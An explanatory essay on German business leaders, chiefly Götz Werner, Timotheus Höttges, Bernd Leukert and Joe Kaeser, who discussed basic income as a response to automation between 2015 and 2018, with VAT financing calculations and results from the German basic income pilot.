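# Joe Kaeser and the German executives who spoke about basic income and automation, 2015–2018

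## Götz Werner's proposal and the German debate before 2015

Between late 2015 and 2018, several well-known German business leaders said that automation might make some form of basic income necessary. Joe Kaeser, chief executive of the engineering group Siemens, spoke in November 2016 of "a kind of basic income", but Siemens said two days later that he was not demanding an unconditional one. Timotheus Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, saw a basic income as a possible answer to digitisation, German executives' term for the spread of software, robots and artificial intelligence through business. Bernd Leukert, a board member of the software company SAP, argued along similar lines. Götz Werner, founder of the drugstore chain dm, had by then campaigned for a basic income for a decade and was the only one of the four with a complete tax model for it.

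An unconditional basic income (*bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*) is a regular payment from the state to every person, with no means test (a check of income and assets) and no duty to work. The sociologist Claus Offe (2005) defined it as a tax-funded payment to individuals that depends only on permanent residence. But in his 2005 essay *Was bringt ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen?*, Werner wanted to pay it only to citizens at first.

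Unlike an unconditional basic income, Hartz IV, the usual name for Germany's benefit for jobseekers from 2005 to 2022, required claimants to show need and a willingness to work. Anyone who turned down an assigned job risked losing money, as Rohleder (2006) explained on the radio in *Bedingungslos*. Including housing costs, the benefit came to about 700 to 800 euros a month. The *Bürgergeld* (citizen's benefit) replaced it in January 2023, with milder penalties but still with a means test. The new name can mislead, because German politicians had long used it for various basic income schemes, some of them conditional. The liberal FDP adopted a *Bürgergeld* in 2005 that required both need and willingness to work, so it falls outside the usual definition of a basic income, as Booms (2010) points out in *Ideal und Konzept des Grundeinkommens*.

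Estimates of how many jobs could be automated gave basic income much of its urgency when Kaeser and the other executives spoke. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated 12% for Germany in 2015, and a 2016 study for the OECD found an average of 9% across its member countries. Most of the gap arises because Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single probability, so that all bookkeepers were at high risk or none were, whereas the later studies looked at the tasks individual workers did. Many people in a threatened occupation also spend part of the day advising customers or sorting out exceptions, which the machines of the time did badly, so fewer jobs counted as high-risk. All three figures describe what seemed technically possible in those years and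 are not forecasts of unemployment.

Switzerland held the first national vote on an unconditional basic income in June 2016, and 23.1% of voters supported it. BIEN (2022), the international network of basic income supporters, called Werner's presentation of the idea an inspiration for the Swiss initiative. His argument is much older than the forecasts, and it began with a complaint about tax.

### From a tax reform to a basic income

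Werner opened his first shop in Karlsruhe in 1973. In Steuerberater Magazin's *Als Unternehmer habe ich niemals einen Cent Steuern bezahlt!* (2007), he recalled that in the third year, after he had put his money into expansion, back taxes on profits and higher advance payments fell due together, and the firm survived only because it had a good bank. His tax adviser Benediktus Hardorp, who was interviewed with him, had argued since 1968 that the state should tax what people take out of the economy, not what they contribute to it. In practice this meant taxing spending instead of earnings, most obviously through value-added tax (VAT). Werner wanted VAT to replace every other tax, including those on wages, profits and capital.

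A well-known difficulty with such a plan is that VAT applies even to basic purchases such as bread, while an income tax normally exempts the first part of a person's earnings. Werner explained how his circle had dealt with this to an audience of more than 1,800 people in Hamburg in September 2006, and Hinweis' *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen* printed the talk. They defined the basic needs of life, estimated the VAT included in their price, and proposed a basic income that would refund this amount to everybody in advance.

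Werner's derivation justifies only part of the income he claimed for it. If a modest life costs 1,000 euros a month including VAT, and VAT is 100% of the price before tax, then the tax paid is 500 euros, and so is the refund. A few months later, in the interview with Steuerberater Magazin, he described the refund as equal to the whole subsistence minimum, which is 1,000 euros in this example. The other 500 euros need a separate justification, which Werner drew from his view of machines.

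Werner thought it a mistake to defend jobs that a machine could do. He told Rohleder that the economy exists to supply people with goods while using as little of their time as possible, not to provide occupational therapy. On this view, a firm that replaces workers with machines has succeeded, but society fails those workers if it still ties their income to the jobs they lost. In an article for a student magazine in autumn 2006, Werner and Presse divided work into "old labour", which produces things and will sooner or later be automated as methods improve, and "new labour", which people do directly with other people: raising children, teaching, nursing, art. They argued that nobody can sensibly measure new labour by output per hour, so society can only make it possible by giving people an income first.

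Werner objected that wage tax and social contributions made people expensive to employ, while depreciation rules favoured machines. A tax on the final product would treat the two alike, making fully automated goods somewhat more expensive and human work cheaper. This is somewhat at odds with his enthusiasm for automation, since cheaper labour weakens the reason to automate. His answer, as far as he had one, was that under a basic income employers would have to pay well for unpleasant work or automate it, and otherwise people would do it themselves, while work that people liked could survive on lower wages.

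The power to refuse work mattered to Werner at least as much as automation did. He held that a labour market is a real market only if workers can turn down work, and he compared the Hartz IV rules to an open prison. Critics told him that his cashiers would quit. Werner says in *Mercator-Professur 2015*, the printed version of two university lectures, that he replied roughly, "Then we know who doesn't really want to work the till."

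When Isenson (2006) reported on Werner for Deutsche Welle in *Guaranteed Income*, Germany had over 5 million unemployed, and Werner could point to them as evidence that full employment was over. By 2015 the number had fallen to about 2.8 million, even though machines had kept improving. In hindsight, Werner seems to have mistaken a bad labour market for a permanent condition. The argument that society has no alternative to a basic income depends on his premise that work was disappearing, but the argument from freedom does not.

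After the business magazine *brand eins* interviewed Werner in 2005, television and the large weeklies took up the story, and by the end of 2006 he was giving up to six lectures a week on basic income. He founded an initiative, *Unternimm die Zukunft*, and in 2007 published the book *Einkommen für alle* (Income for All). Both support and opposition crossed party lines. Booms records a Christian Democratic state premier with his own model, a Left Party divided on the question, and a Green party conference that voted against a basic income in November 2007. In a critical radio essay, NDR Kultur (2013) warned listeners to check who was asking for what, because some market liberals saw the payment as a cheap way to support workers nobody needed. Ronald Blaschke of the campaign group Netzwerk Grundeinkommen was more optimistic, telling Brumm (2014) in *Bilanzgespräch* that the discussion had reached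 the middle of society. No governing party had adopted the idea, though, and Werner was still its best-known German advocate when the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revisited him in 2016.

### How much money, and at what rate of VAT

Werner is usually associated with a basic income of 1,000 euros a month for everyone, but the figures he gave varied. In April 2006 he proposed starting at 800 euros and rising to 1,500. In Hamburg that September he named 950 to 1,000 euros, enough to live modestly and take part in cultural life. In October he told Andreas Möckli of the *Basler Zeitung* that the payments could begin at 750 to 850 euros, about what an unemployed person already received. Children would get less.

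Accounts of the proposal give the VAT rate as both 50% and 100%. Rohleder reported about 50% in April 2006. In Hamburg five months later, Werner said the rate would have to be 100% if everything stayed as it was, because the state took up half of national output, but that a better tax system would bring so much prosperity that 40% to 50% would do. Hardorp repeated the 100% in the interview of January 2007 and added that this equals a tax burden of 50%, which has probably caused some of the confusion. He was correct, because a tax of 100% on a net price of 10 euros makes a till price of 20 euros, half of which is tax. A VAT rate of 50% is a much lighter tax, which takes 5 euros out of 15, or a third.

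The German state at its existing size therefore required a rate of 100%, and a rate of 40% to 50% depended on hoped-for growth. By Werner's reasoning, the rate equals public spending divided by private spending before tax. For it to fall from 100% to 50%, private spending would have to double while public spending stayed the same. The economy would have to grow by half, which takes about 20 years at real growth of 2% a year.

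His timetable also falls short of 100%. He told Möckli that VAT could rise by one percentage point a year, to 44% after 25 years. That matches a start from the 19% rate due to apply from January 2007, and at that pace VAT would take 81 years to reach 100%. In Hamburg he had spoken of the same yearly increase over only 10 to 20 years, which would have left the rate below 40%.

### A worked example

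Call the VAT rate on the net price *t* and the monthly basic income *B*. Out of every euro a person spends at the till, *t*/(1 + *t*) is tax. Someone who spends *S* euros a month therefore pays *S* × *t*/(1 + *t*) in VAT and receives *B*. The two amounts cancel when

*S* = *B*(1 + *t*)/*t*.

With a basic income of 1,000 euros a month, a person who spends 2,000 euros a month breaks even at a VAT rate of 100%, and one who spends 3,000 breaks even at 50%. At either rate, someone who spends 1,400 euros a month receives more than they pay in VAT, while someone who spends 4,000 pays more than they receive.

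| | Spends 1,400 euros | Spends 4,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| VAT paid at a rate of 100% | 700 euros | 2,000 euros |
| Balance after the basic income | receives 300 euros | pays 1,000 euros |
| VAT paid at a rate of 50% | 467 euros | 1,333 euros |
| Balance after the basic income | receives 533 euros | pays 333 euros |

The flat rate thus becomes progressive, at least relative to spending. At 100% VAT, the second person pays the state a quarter of their spending after subtracting the basic income, and someone who spends 10,000 euros pays 40%. The share keeps rising with spending but never reaches half. Werner meant this when he said that the basic income supplied the social element that VAT lacks.

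A person breaks even here when the VAT they pay equals their basic income. Whether they are better off than under the old system also depends on the taxes and benefits that disappear, and above all on prices.

Paying about 82 million people 1,000 euros a month would cost 984 billion euros a year, before deducting the benefits it would replace. This assumes that children receive the full amount.

### Does the tax fall on the poor?

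Poor households spend nearly all their income and rich ones do not, so Möckli objected that people on low incomes would pay a larger percentage in tax than people on high incomes. Werner replied that they already do, because firms add every tax to their prices. He said that as an entrepreneur he had, economically speaking, never paid a cent of tax himself, because he had passed it all on to customers, and that a firm that could not do this would go under. He argued that if these hidden taxes were abolished and VAT were raised by the same amount, prices would stay roughly the same and poor customers would also have a basic income.

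The 2005 essay explains the mechanism in more detail. Everyone receives the basic income, and employers lower wages by the same amount. Their costs fall, competition forces them to lower net prices, and the state raises VAT enough to offset the drop. An employee who used to earn 2,500 euros now gets 1,500 from the firm and 1,000 from the state, and pays the same at the supermarket as before.

An article that costs 119 euros with 19% VAT costs 100 euros before tax. To keep the shop price at 119 euros, the net price would have to fall by about 40%, to 59.50 euros, if VAT were 100%, and by about 21% if VAT were 50%. This is at least conceivable for goods made in Germany with a lot of German labour, since Werner put taxes and social contributions at 40% of labour costs and wages would drop as well. It is much less conceivable for imports, because the plan would not lower wages or taxes in the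 countries they come from. Werner conceded that importers would have to cut their prices or sell less, and expected higher export earnings to make up for the lost purchasing power. Werner and Presse also allowed that some companies would at first keep the savings, until competitors with lower prices forced them to follow. If shop prices did rise, people living on the basic income alone would feel it first. Grundke (2018), in *The same money for all?*, still listed the loss of purchasing power among the standard arguments against a VAT-funded scheme.

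Werner's reply is weaker for very high incomes. Steuerberater Magazin described a man with an income of a million euros who pays about 500,000 in tax. Under the new system he would spend perhaps 200,000 and pay 100,000 in tax, and the magazine asked whether that was unsocial. Werner answered that a true miser would already have moved to a tax haven. He added that a rich workaholic who never spends anything has a small income in real terms, because he makes little use of other people's work while his savings finance investment, and that he pays once he uses the power his money gives him. But after his basic income of 12,000 euros is deducted, the millionaire pays 88,000, or less than 9% of his income, while the person in the table who has 4,000 euros a month and spends all of it pays 25%. This is fair only if, as Werner believed, wealth gives its owner nothing until it is spent. The magazine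 objected that a millionaire can choose how to live and others cannot, and Werner granted that this was a question of power.

### Could the state finance it?

Werner and Hardorp often divided existing social spending by the number of inhabitants. Hardorp started from 800 billion euros a year and got about 800 euros a month per person. Werner told Möckli that spending was 720 billion and also got about 800, although the division gives closer to 730. Thomas Straubhaar, an economist who shared the stage with Werner in Hamburg and also favoured a basic income, used the 2003 figure of 620 billion and got 7,500 euros a year, or 625 a month. Each payment would use up the entire welfare budget, including pensions, and none reaches 1,000 euros a month.

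Joachim Mitschke, an economist who had long worked on a means-tested alternative, called the plan unaffordable. He told Rohleder that a 50% VAT would raise about 440 billion euros, while a basic income of 1,500 euros would cost 1.3 trillion, more than half of German output. The 440 billion would pay each citizen some 450 euros a month.

With the milder numbers, Mitschke's revenue figure implies taxable sales of 880 billion euros a year before tax. If the VAT rate doubled to 100% and people went on buying exactly as much as before, VAT would bring in 880 billion. A basic income of 1,000 euros a month would cost 984 billion, so the revenue would not cover it, and because Werner's proposal would abolish all other taxes, nothing would be left for schools, courts or roads. The break-even formula gives the same result. The average German would spend about 1,800 euros a month at the till, including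 VAT, which is below the break-even line of 2,000. The average person would therefore receive more than they paid in tax, and the scheme could not balance. Taxing things now exempt from VAT, such as rents, would bring in more, but it would also fall heavily on poor tenants.

Werner had two replies. He said such calculations leave out the effect of a basic income on people's motivation and imagination, and the savings from abolishing the welfare bureaucracy. Both effects may well exist, but he put no number on either. His more fundamental reply, which BIEN recalls him giving often, was that the basic income is already financed. He argued that everyone in Germany must already be living on something, that the goods therefore exist, and that the payment merely replaces the first part of each person's existing wage, pension or benefit. This is right about the goods, and it usefully corrects anyone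 who treats the 984 billion as new consumption, but it does not show that a tax can collect the money. When an employer pays 1,000 euros less in wages and the state pays 1,000 euros more, the state still has to raise that 1,000 euros from somebody, and Mitschke's complaint was that it would end up subsidising almost the whole German wage bill. Werner welcomed the subsidy, which he thought would draw jobs back into the country.

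Straubhaar objected that with VAT at 40% in Germany and 7% in Switzerland, people would earn their money in Germany and spend it in Switzerland. Werner replied that German VAT was already more than twice the Swiss rate, yet Swiss customers crowded into his shops along the border. But lower German prices can easily outweigh a gap of nine percentage points, so his example is poor evidence about a gap of 33, let alone 93.

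Straubhaar preferred to cap VAT at 25%, add a 25% income tax, pay about 600 euros a month and abolish statutory pension, health and unemployment insurance in return. His plan came much closer to covering its costs, but the payment was below Hartz IV. Gustav Horn, who directed another economic institute, told Isenson that he found the proposals "either illusory or brutal", because nobody had shown how to pay for the generous version and the cheaper one would make people on welfare poorer. Werner never produced figures for a plan that avoided both problems. When Höttges took up the subject, he looked instead to the profits of internet companies for funding.

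## Timotheus Höttges and Bernd Leukert: basic income as an answer to digitisation

Höttges told the weekly *Die Zeit* at the end of December 2015 that an unconditional basic income could be a solution, though "not today, not tomorrow", and only in a society that had gone through the upheaval of digitisation. He had been chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, for about two years. BIEN, which summarised his interviews in English, reports that he thought people in such a society would need basic security and that taxes on the profits of big internet firms could pay for it.

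BIEN also reports that Höttges repeated this position in *Die Zeit* on 14 January 2016. This may be the same interview as the earlier one, because BIEN gives that date for an interview by Giovanni di Lorenzo, the paper's editor, but elsewhere lists it under the same headline for 30 December 2015.

In February Höttges spoke to about 70 guests of a foundation in Stuttgart. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Networked World* (2016), he told them that computers now did mental as well as physical work and threatened many kinds of job, but that new kinds would appear and the work of the future would be more fulfilling. He suggested new systems of social security and mentioned an unconditional basic income, funded by taxing profits, as one possibility. Werner had argued that machines would sooner or later take over the production of goods, whereas Höttges expected work to change its form.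 This weaker premise is easier to defend because it could still be true if unemployment fell.

### The argument of December 2016

Höttges gave his fullest explanation in an interview of 20 December 2016 with Ina Karabasz of the business daily *Handelsblatt*. According to BIEN's summary, he said that jobs were becoming more project-based and permanent full-time employment less normal. Digitisation was adding to this by destroying some jobs, including, he admitted, some at Telekom, and by requiring more specialised skills in others. Workers should therefore expect periods of unemployment, retraining or part-time work. The welfare state would have to support them through these periods, and he thought Germany's was badly equipped to do so. He asked why an unconditional basic income should not replace its complex system of support.

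BIEN has an obvious interest in finding prominent allies, but it printed these last sentences in the original German, and Höttges himself uses the word "unconditional" in them. The label therefore fits him better than Kaeser, whom the same interview mentions as a sympathiser.

Suppose a designer earns 4,000 euros a month on a three-month project and then nothing for two months. To get Hartz IV during the gap, the designer would have to apply, disclose savings, and be ready to accept an assigned job, perhaps in the middle of a course. Under a basic income, the designer would receive the same basic income payment in all five months, and no official would need to check whether the designer was retraining, looking for work or doing nothing.

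This is a good argument for helping people during the gaps, but it less clearly supports paying people who have none. Germany could also extend unemployment insurance or pay people to retrain, at a much lower gross cost. Höttges's remarks on dignity provide part of the case for paying everyone. He said that the existing system makes a supplicant of anyone who needs help, whereas nobody has to ask for a payment that everyone receives. He also expected a basic income to encourage entrepreneurship, presumably because a founder whose firm fails would still have something to live on.

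His other reason for supporting a basic income was that it would bring more respect for people who do unpaid work, such as caring for ailing parents. BIEN connects this with his earlier argument in the interview that revenue no longer measures productivity well, because people now create and share so much information for free, as on Wikipedia. If prices don't reflect a good deal of useful work, then a benefit that depends on doing or seeking paid work doesn't reward it either. Werner and Presse had said much the same about "new labour" ten years earlier.

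Höttges conceded that some people would take the money and contribute nothing, but he denied that this would produce a "society of loafers", because people find meaning and identity in work. In Deutsche Telekom's *We're constantly being manipulated*, the English text of a *Handelsblatt* interview, he described young founders in Silicon Valley who had sold a company and never needed to earn money again, but still started new projects. These founders chose their own work and had been unusually successful at it, so they are poor evidence for how people in other positions, such as cashiers, would respond to a basic income.

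Thomas Sattelberger, a former member of Telekom's board, complained in *Führungszeugnis* (2017) that talk of handing out money obscured the more important debate about new forms of work.

Höttges did not say when the society he had in mind would arrive. In 2026, still chief executive, he said that there was "no future without AI", according to TelecomTV's *DT CEO* (2026). Deutsche Telekom's *progress happens where ai and sovereignty come together* reports that he stressed investment in networks, data centres and computing power at the opening of the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair. It is unclear from these remarks whether he still favours a basic income or thinks its time has come.

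### Paying for it out of profits

Höttges broadened his funding idea during 2016. In *Die Zeit* he had named the profits of big internet firms as a source of funding. By December he was telling *Handelsblatt* that the state must tax and redistribute corporate profits as a matter of "justice, fairness and solidarity", and that a basic income belonged in a wider package that included tax reform. He had discussed basic income with Werner, who instead wanted to abolish taxes on profits and tax only consumption.

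The idea behind taxing profits is sound. If a company replaces employees with software, some of their former wages become profit for that company or for the software's seller. The state loses income tax and social contributions on those wages, and a tax on profits would recover part of the loss. The tax would raise more as digitisation shifted more income from wages to profits.

Höttges left open how large the payment would be, what tax rate he wanted and which benefits it would replace. The additional cost depends heavily on which benefits are replaced. Werner's proposal of 1,000 euros a month for everyone would cost 984 billion euros a year, while German social spending at the time was roughly 900 billion, including pensions and health care. If the basic income replaced all of that spending, the state would need only about 84 billion more, but many pensioners would lose money and everyone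 would have to buy health insurance out of the 1,000 euros. If it replaced only the benefits for people out of work, most of the 984 billion would be new spending. The phrase "complex system of support" could refer to either set of benefits, or something in between.

The internet firms could not have covered the larger bill. In the interview that Telekom published in English, Höttges put the combined market value of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon at about 1.6 trillion euros. Even if Germany could have seized all four companies and sold them at that price, the proceeds would have paid for the basic income for less than 20 months. A company's annual profit is a small fraction of its value, and Germany could expect to tax only the profit earned there. Höttges could reply that he was describing a later society with much larger profits. He may be right about that, but the proposal then depends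 on forecasts of both profits and jobs, and he gave no figures for either.

He also had a commercial interest in the matter, because Telekom's networks carried the internet firms' traffic and free messaging services competed with its text messages. In the same interview he pointed out that the four American companies were worth more than all 30 firms in the DAX, Germany's main share index, and said that they bought up whatever looked promising. He found it absurd that Facebook had needed less than a month to get European permission to take over WhatsApp, when a telephone company had to wait a year and a half to buy a mobile operator. In January 2016, in Deutsche Telekom's *Primal fear of all things digital*, he had warned of the dominance of US and Asian corporations.

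Höttges was ready to charge smaller companies too. *Internet-Maut durch die Hintertür*, an article on a German start-up news site, quotes his proposal that start-ups give up a few percent of their revenue in return for good transmission quality, which he called a "fair contribution". A special tax on internet profits would thus have fallen on businesses that he already thought should pay more, including to Telekom. This is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though it does not make it wrong. The December 2016 version is less open to suspicion of self-interest, because a tax on all corporate profits would fall on Telekom as well.

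### Leukert and the divided society

Bernd Leukert sat on the board of SAP, whose software large companies were using to automate office work such as accounting, purchasing and personnel. On 21 January 2016 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview with him by Carsten Knop under the headline "Ein Grundeinkommen hilft allen" (A basic income helps everyone). According to BIEN's summary, Leukert recommended a basic income to give everybody a fair income in the digital economy. Without one, he feared, society could split into a wealthy, well-paid minority and a majority whose pay was threatened by digitisation. Like Höttges, he regarded it as a long-term solution. Five days later the economics editor of the paper's Sunday edition replied with a hostile opinion piece, according to the blog post *railing against universal basic income* (2016).

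Höttges worried mainly about people who move in and out of work. The majority Leukert described may have jobs all year round and still fall behind, so for him a basic income has to support people between jobs and also prevent a social split between two groups whose earnings are diverging.

BIEN notes that Leukert, unlike Höttges, did not discuss funding. This omission is more serious in his case because he proposed basic income to prevent a split in society, and an equal payment to everyone does not narrow the gap in euros. For example, if two people who earn 10,000 and 2,000 euros a month each receive 1,000 more, they have 11,000 and 3,000, and the difference is still 8,000. If a 50% tax on earnings funds the payment, they end up with 6,000 and 2,000, and the difference falls to 4,000. That reduction comes entirely from the tax, which Leukert's proposal does not include, while the payment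 offsets what the poorer person pays in tax.

It is also unclear how unconditional Leukert meant the basic income to be, because BIEN's summary refers only to a "Basic Income" and does not quote him.

### Would people go on working?

A German experiment later tested something close to Höttges's prediction about loafers. In August 2020 the association Mein Grundeinkommen, which raffles donor-funded basic incomes, and the research institute DIW Berlin invited applications for a trial. Around 140,000 private donors funded it, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The researchers published their main results on 9 April 2025.

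More than two million people applied. According to *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025), the researchers restricted the trial to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had a personal income of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month and had not been unemployed for more than a year. They sorted suitable applicants into blocks of 32 similar people and randomly chose two from each block to receive the money. The rest formed the control group. Recipients got 1,200 euros a month, tax-free, for three years from June 2021, and could earn as much or as little as they liked on top of that. The Basic Income Pilot Project's *Study design* lists 122 recipients. The published analysis compares 107 recipients with 1,580 people in the control group.

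Bernhard and colleagues checked participants' survey answers against social security records, which cover 99 of the recipients and 1,278 of the other participants. The table shows each group's average change from before the payments to the three years of payments.

| | Basic income group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | +1.4 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Share in employment (percentage points) | −4.5 | −4.2 | −0.3 |
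| Share self-employed (percentage points) | +1.4 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Share in training or education (percentage points) | −2.9 | −5.5 | +2.6 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. Recipients did not leave their jobs, and the researchers can rule out an effect on employment of more than about five percentage points in either direction. Recipients worked longer than before, but their hours rose by 1.3 a week less than the control group's. With so few recipients, the data are compatible with anything from about 3.3 hours less to 0.6 hours more. About 3% of recipients seem to have moved from full-time to part-time work. This would cost the state around 90 euros a month per recipient in lower taxes and social contributions, or 7.5% of the payment, though that estimate is also too imprecise to exclude zero.

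Höttges was right on the narrow question, but his other expectations held up less well. Self-employment did not clearly rise in the trial, although the share may have been growing towards the end, and the increase in training was too small to distinguish from chance. Recipients also sent fewer job applications than the control group, about one every six months instead of one and a half, which does not suggest that security made people more mobile. The clearest benefits were psychological. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, found significantly better mental health and higher life satisfaction among recipients. Recipients saved about a third of the money and gave nearly 8% of it to charities, family or friends.

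American results are somewhat less favourable to him. Bernhard and colleagues cite a recent experiment in two US states in which working hours fell by one to two a week, much as in Germany, but labour market participation also fell, by 3.9 percentage points.

A trial of this kind leaves out most of what would make a national basic income difficult. Recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, and a 30-year-old who gives up a career for three years of payments may regret it for decades, so a lifelong payment might have a larger effect. The 107 recipients were also too few to change wages or prices in a country of more than 80 million people, whereas a national scheme might change both. The payment came on top of the existing welfare state, so the researchers could not test Höttges's proposal to replace that system. Everyone in the trial lived alone, so it is a poor guide to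 what parents would do.

Above all, nobody in the trial had to pay for the basic income. Basic Income Pilot Project's *How does a basic income change our society?*, a 2020 brochure for applicants, describes the payment as an idealised basic income without a financing model and announces a later study with a simulated tax of 50% on all other income. The recipients had an average net income of about 1,945 euros a month. If the tax applied to that sum, they would have paid about 972 euros and gained 228 euros instead of 1,200. They would also have kept only half of any further earnings, which is a much stronger reason to work less than a gift from donors. Höttges would have taxed profits instead. The effect of that on jobs would depend on how companies responded, which a study of recipients cannot measure.

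The trial also excluded people who had been unemployed for more than a year, so it cannot show what a basic income would do for them. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), Maximilian Kasy, one of the trial's researchers, and Lukas Lehner argue that cash brings autonomy and security but does not by itself give people meaning, social contact or a structure to the day, and that the long-term unemployed may gain more from a guaranteed job. A pilot scheme in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered such jobs to people who had been out of work for at least nine months, and nearly everyone accepted. That supports Höttges's belief that people want to work for more than money, but it is at least as good an argument for a job guarantee as for a basic income.

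## Joe Kaeser: what he said and what he corrected

On 20 November 2016 the German daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published an article by Max Hägler headlined "Siemens-Chef plädiert für ein Grundeinkommen" (Siemens chief argues for a basic income). It reported on remarks Joe Kaeser had made at the newspaper's economic summit in Berlin. According to BIEN, Kaeser said a basic income would eventually be necessary to protect workers who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence and automation.

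On 22 November the Siemens press office tweeted that Kaeser was not demanding an unconditional basic income. BIEN explains that he thought the state must offset the hardship of people whose jobs suffer from technological progress, but did not think its support had to be unconditional. A later BIEN article attributes the tweet to Kaeser himself, which is probably loose wording.

Kaeser's German words survive in other people's quotations. In slides for a basic income campaign, Kaspar (2018) quotes "eine Art Grundeinkommen" (a kind of basic income). A news item of 23 November in the metalworkers' union IG Metall's *Archiv der Meldungen* (2016) quotes "völlig unvermeidlich" (completely unavoidable). It also quotes his reason, that some people would fall by the wayside because they could no longer keep up with the speed of the world.

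The union's headline quotes "Grundeinkommen völlig unvermeidlich" but omits the words "eine Art" ("a kind of"), which leave room for conditions. The item below it says Kaeser considered an unconditional basic income unavoidable, a day after Siemens had denied that he was demanding one.

Calling something unavoidable is also different from demanding it. Kaeser was partly predicting that a kind of basic income would be unavoidable, though he also thought the state ought to help. Kaspar's slides nevertheless describe him as demanding "a kind of basic income", and the newspaper's headline described him as arguing for one.

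In the tweet, Kaeser declined to demand an unconditional basic income, which is not the same as opposing one. BIEN calls the tweet a disavowal, but as far as the record shows, he neither supported an unconditional payment nor ruled one out. The correction is also compatible with what he had said two days earlier, so it looks more like a clarification than a retreat.

### What "a kind of basic income" could mean

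Suppose a 52-year-old machine operator loses her job to new software. She has 60,000 euros in savings and a partner with a good salary. She receives unemployment insurance for about a year. What she receives after that depends on which kind of basic income Kaeser had in mind.

| Possible meaning | What she receives | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional basic income of 1,000 euros a month | 1,000 euros a month, and her partner gets the same | Nothing |
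| Means-tested minimum | Probably nothing, because of the savings and her partner's salary | Disclose her finances and, under rules like those of Hartz IV, accept work |
| Retraining allowance | A payment while she is on a course | Attend the course |

Kaeser's phrase easily fits the first two. It fits the third only loosely, because an allowance that ends with the course is not much of a basic income, though it would still be income support for someone who had fallen behind.

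If he meant the means-tested minimum, he was forecasting something Germany already had, Hartz IV. The Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 2010 that the state must guarantee everyone a decent minimum. It is more charitable to assume that he expected something better than Hartz IV, perhaps a higher payment or milder penalties for refusing work. BIEN does not report an amount or a way of paying for it, so it is impossible to say how much better.

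### Does his argument lead to an unconditional payment?

Kaeser's reasoning, with one unstated step filled in, goes roughly like this:

1. Digitisation changes work faster than some people can adapt.
2. Those people will lose their jobs or a large part of their income.
3. Society must provide for people in that position.
4. Some form of income support is therefore unavoidable.

The conclusion follows, but it is modest, because all three premises concern *some* people and give no reason to pay the rest. Kaeser would have needed a further premise to conclude that everyone should be paid.

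Officials cannot tell whether someone lost work to automation or for another reason. This is a possible argument against means testing, but a weak one, because a means-tested benefit does not depend on the cause. Under Hartz IV, officials had to establish that a claimant was poor, not why the claimant had lost work. Höttges's argument that applying for help humiliates people would be stronger, since it applies to any means test, but BIEN does not report that Kaeser used it.

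If two million people could not keep up and each received 1,000 euros a month, the cost would be 24 billion euros a year. Paying everyone the same amount would cost 984 billion euros, about 41 times as much, before some of it is recovered through taxes.

His premises weaken the case for the work requirement more than the case for the means test. Hartz IV put pressure on claimants to take a job, which makes sense if there are jobs they could do. If a person cannot keep up with the labour market, a penalty for turning down work will make them poorer without making them employable. So Kaeser had part of an argument for a benefit that still depends on need but not on willingness to work.

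Even that benefit would require somebody to decide whether a claimant cannot keep up or would just rather not, and they will sometimes get it wrong. An unconditional payment avoids the decision. This seems to me the most direct way to get from Kaeser's premises to the position that newspapers and campaigners attributed to him, but it needs an argument about officials' mistakes, and his reported argument was about the speed of technology.

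### How fast is too fast?

Kaeser had set out his view of that speed a month before the summit, in *Führen im digitalen Zeitalter*, a speech to the Übersee-Club in Hamburg on 18 October (Kaeser, 2016). He described digitisation as a merciless contest that eliminates the weakest link, and called this "digital Darwinism". By weak links he meant companies that add nothing of value between producer and customer, and most of his evidence was about companies too.

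He pointed out, for instance, that a firm now stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for about 16 years on average, compared with 60 years in the 1960s. This is a poor measure of what happens to workers, because a company can leave the index when a competitor buys it, and its employees may keep their jobs.

His example from Siemens is more relevant. In 1980 the company introduced a digital switching system for public telephone networks, and in less than ten years it led the world market. Towards the end of the decade, some young men from Silicon Valley came to Munich looking for investors in their idea of telephone calls over the internet. The Siemens experts sent them away, saying that it would never work and that if it could, Siemens would already have invented it. Kaeser said that the start-up grew into the network company Cisco, while Siemens eventually had to give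 up a business that had brought in more than a quarter of its revenue, and many people lost their jobs.

These workers lost their jobs to a rival's product after their managers backed the wrong technology. They had not been slow to adapt, and no machine had replaced them on the factory floor. The cause hardly matters for income support, since they needed money either way, but it weakens the suggestion that people fall behind because they personally cannot keep up.

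Elsewhere in the speech he gave an example of actual automation. Siemens could by then resolve 85% of the alarms from 10,000 wind turbines remotely, which presumably saves service technicians many trips. Kaeser presented this as a new kind of business, in which Siemens guarantees that a turbine will run instead of only selling it. He did not discuss what it meant for the technicians.

He acknowledged that many people were afraid an algorithm or a robot would take over their work. He said politicians, companies, scientists and the media should take this fear seriously, and that digitisation had to be "inclusive", so that every part of society gained from it. He did not mention a basic income. He also complained that hard-working people who create jobs have to defend themselves for earning a few euros more than those who call for the state to fix things.

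Anyone who had heard that complaint in October had reason to doubt in November that Kaeser wanted the state to pay everyone regardless of effort, but the complaint is consistent with support for a conditional benefit. He also asked for more tolerance of founders who fail and try again, which is close to Höttges's hope that a basic income would encourage entrepreneurship. Kaeser's own way of encouraging it was next47, a new Siemens unit for start-ups with a budget of one billion euros over five years.

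### Training, and then housing

After the correction, Kaeser talked mostly about training. On 1 February 2017 he told shareholders that Siemens was spending around 500 million euros a year on training and continuing education (Kaeser 2017, *Annual Shareholders’ Meeting of Siemens AG*). Electrical engineers learned robotics, and service technicians learned to analyse operating data. For the workforce of nearly 370,000 he had cited in Hamburg, the spending comes to about 1,350 euros per employee per year.

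That is a large sum for a company to spend, and it may well keep people in work. But it helps only people Siemens already employs, not a bookkeeper whom another firm replaces with new software.

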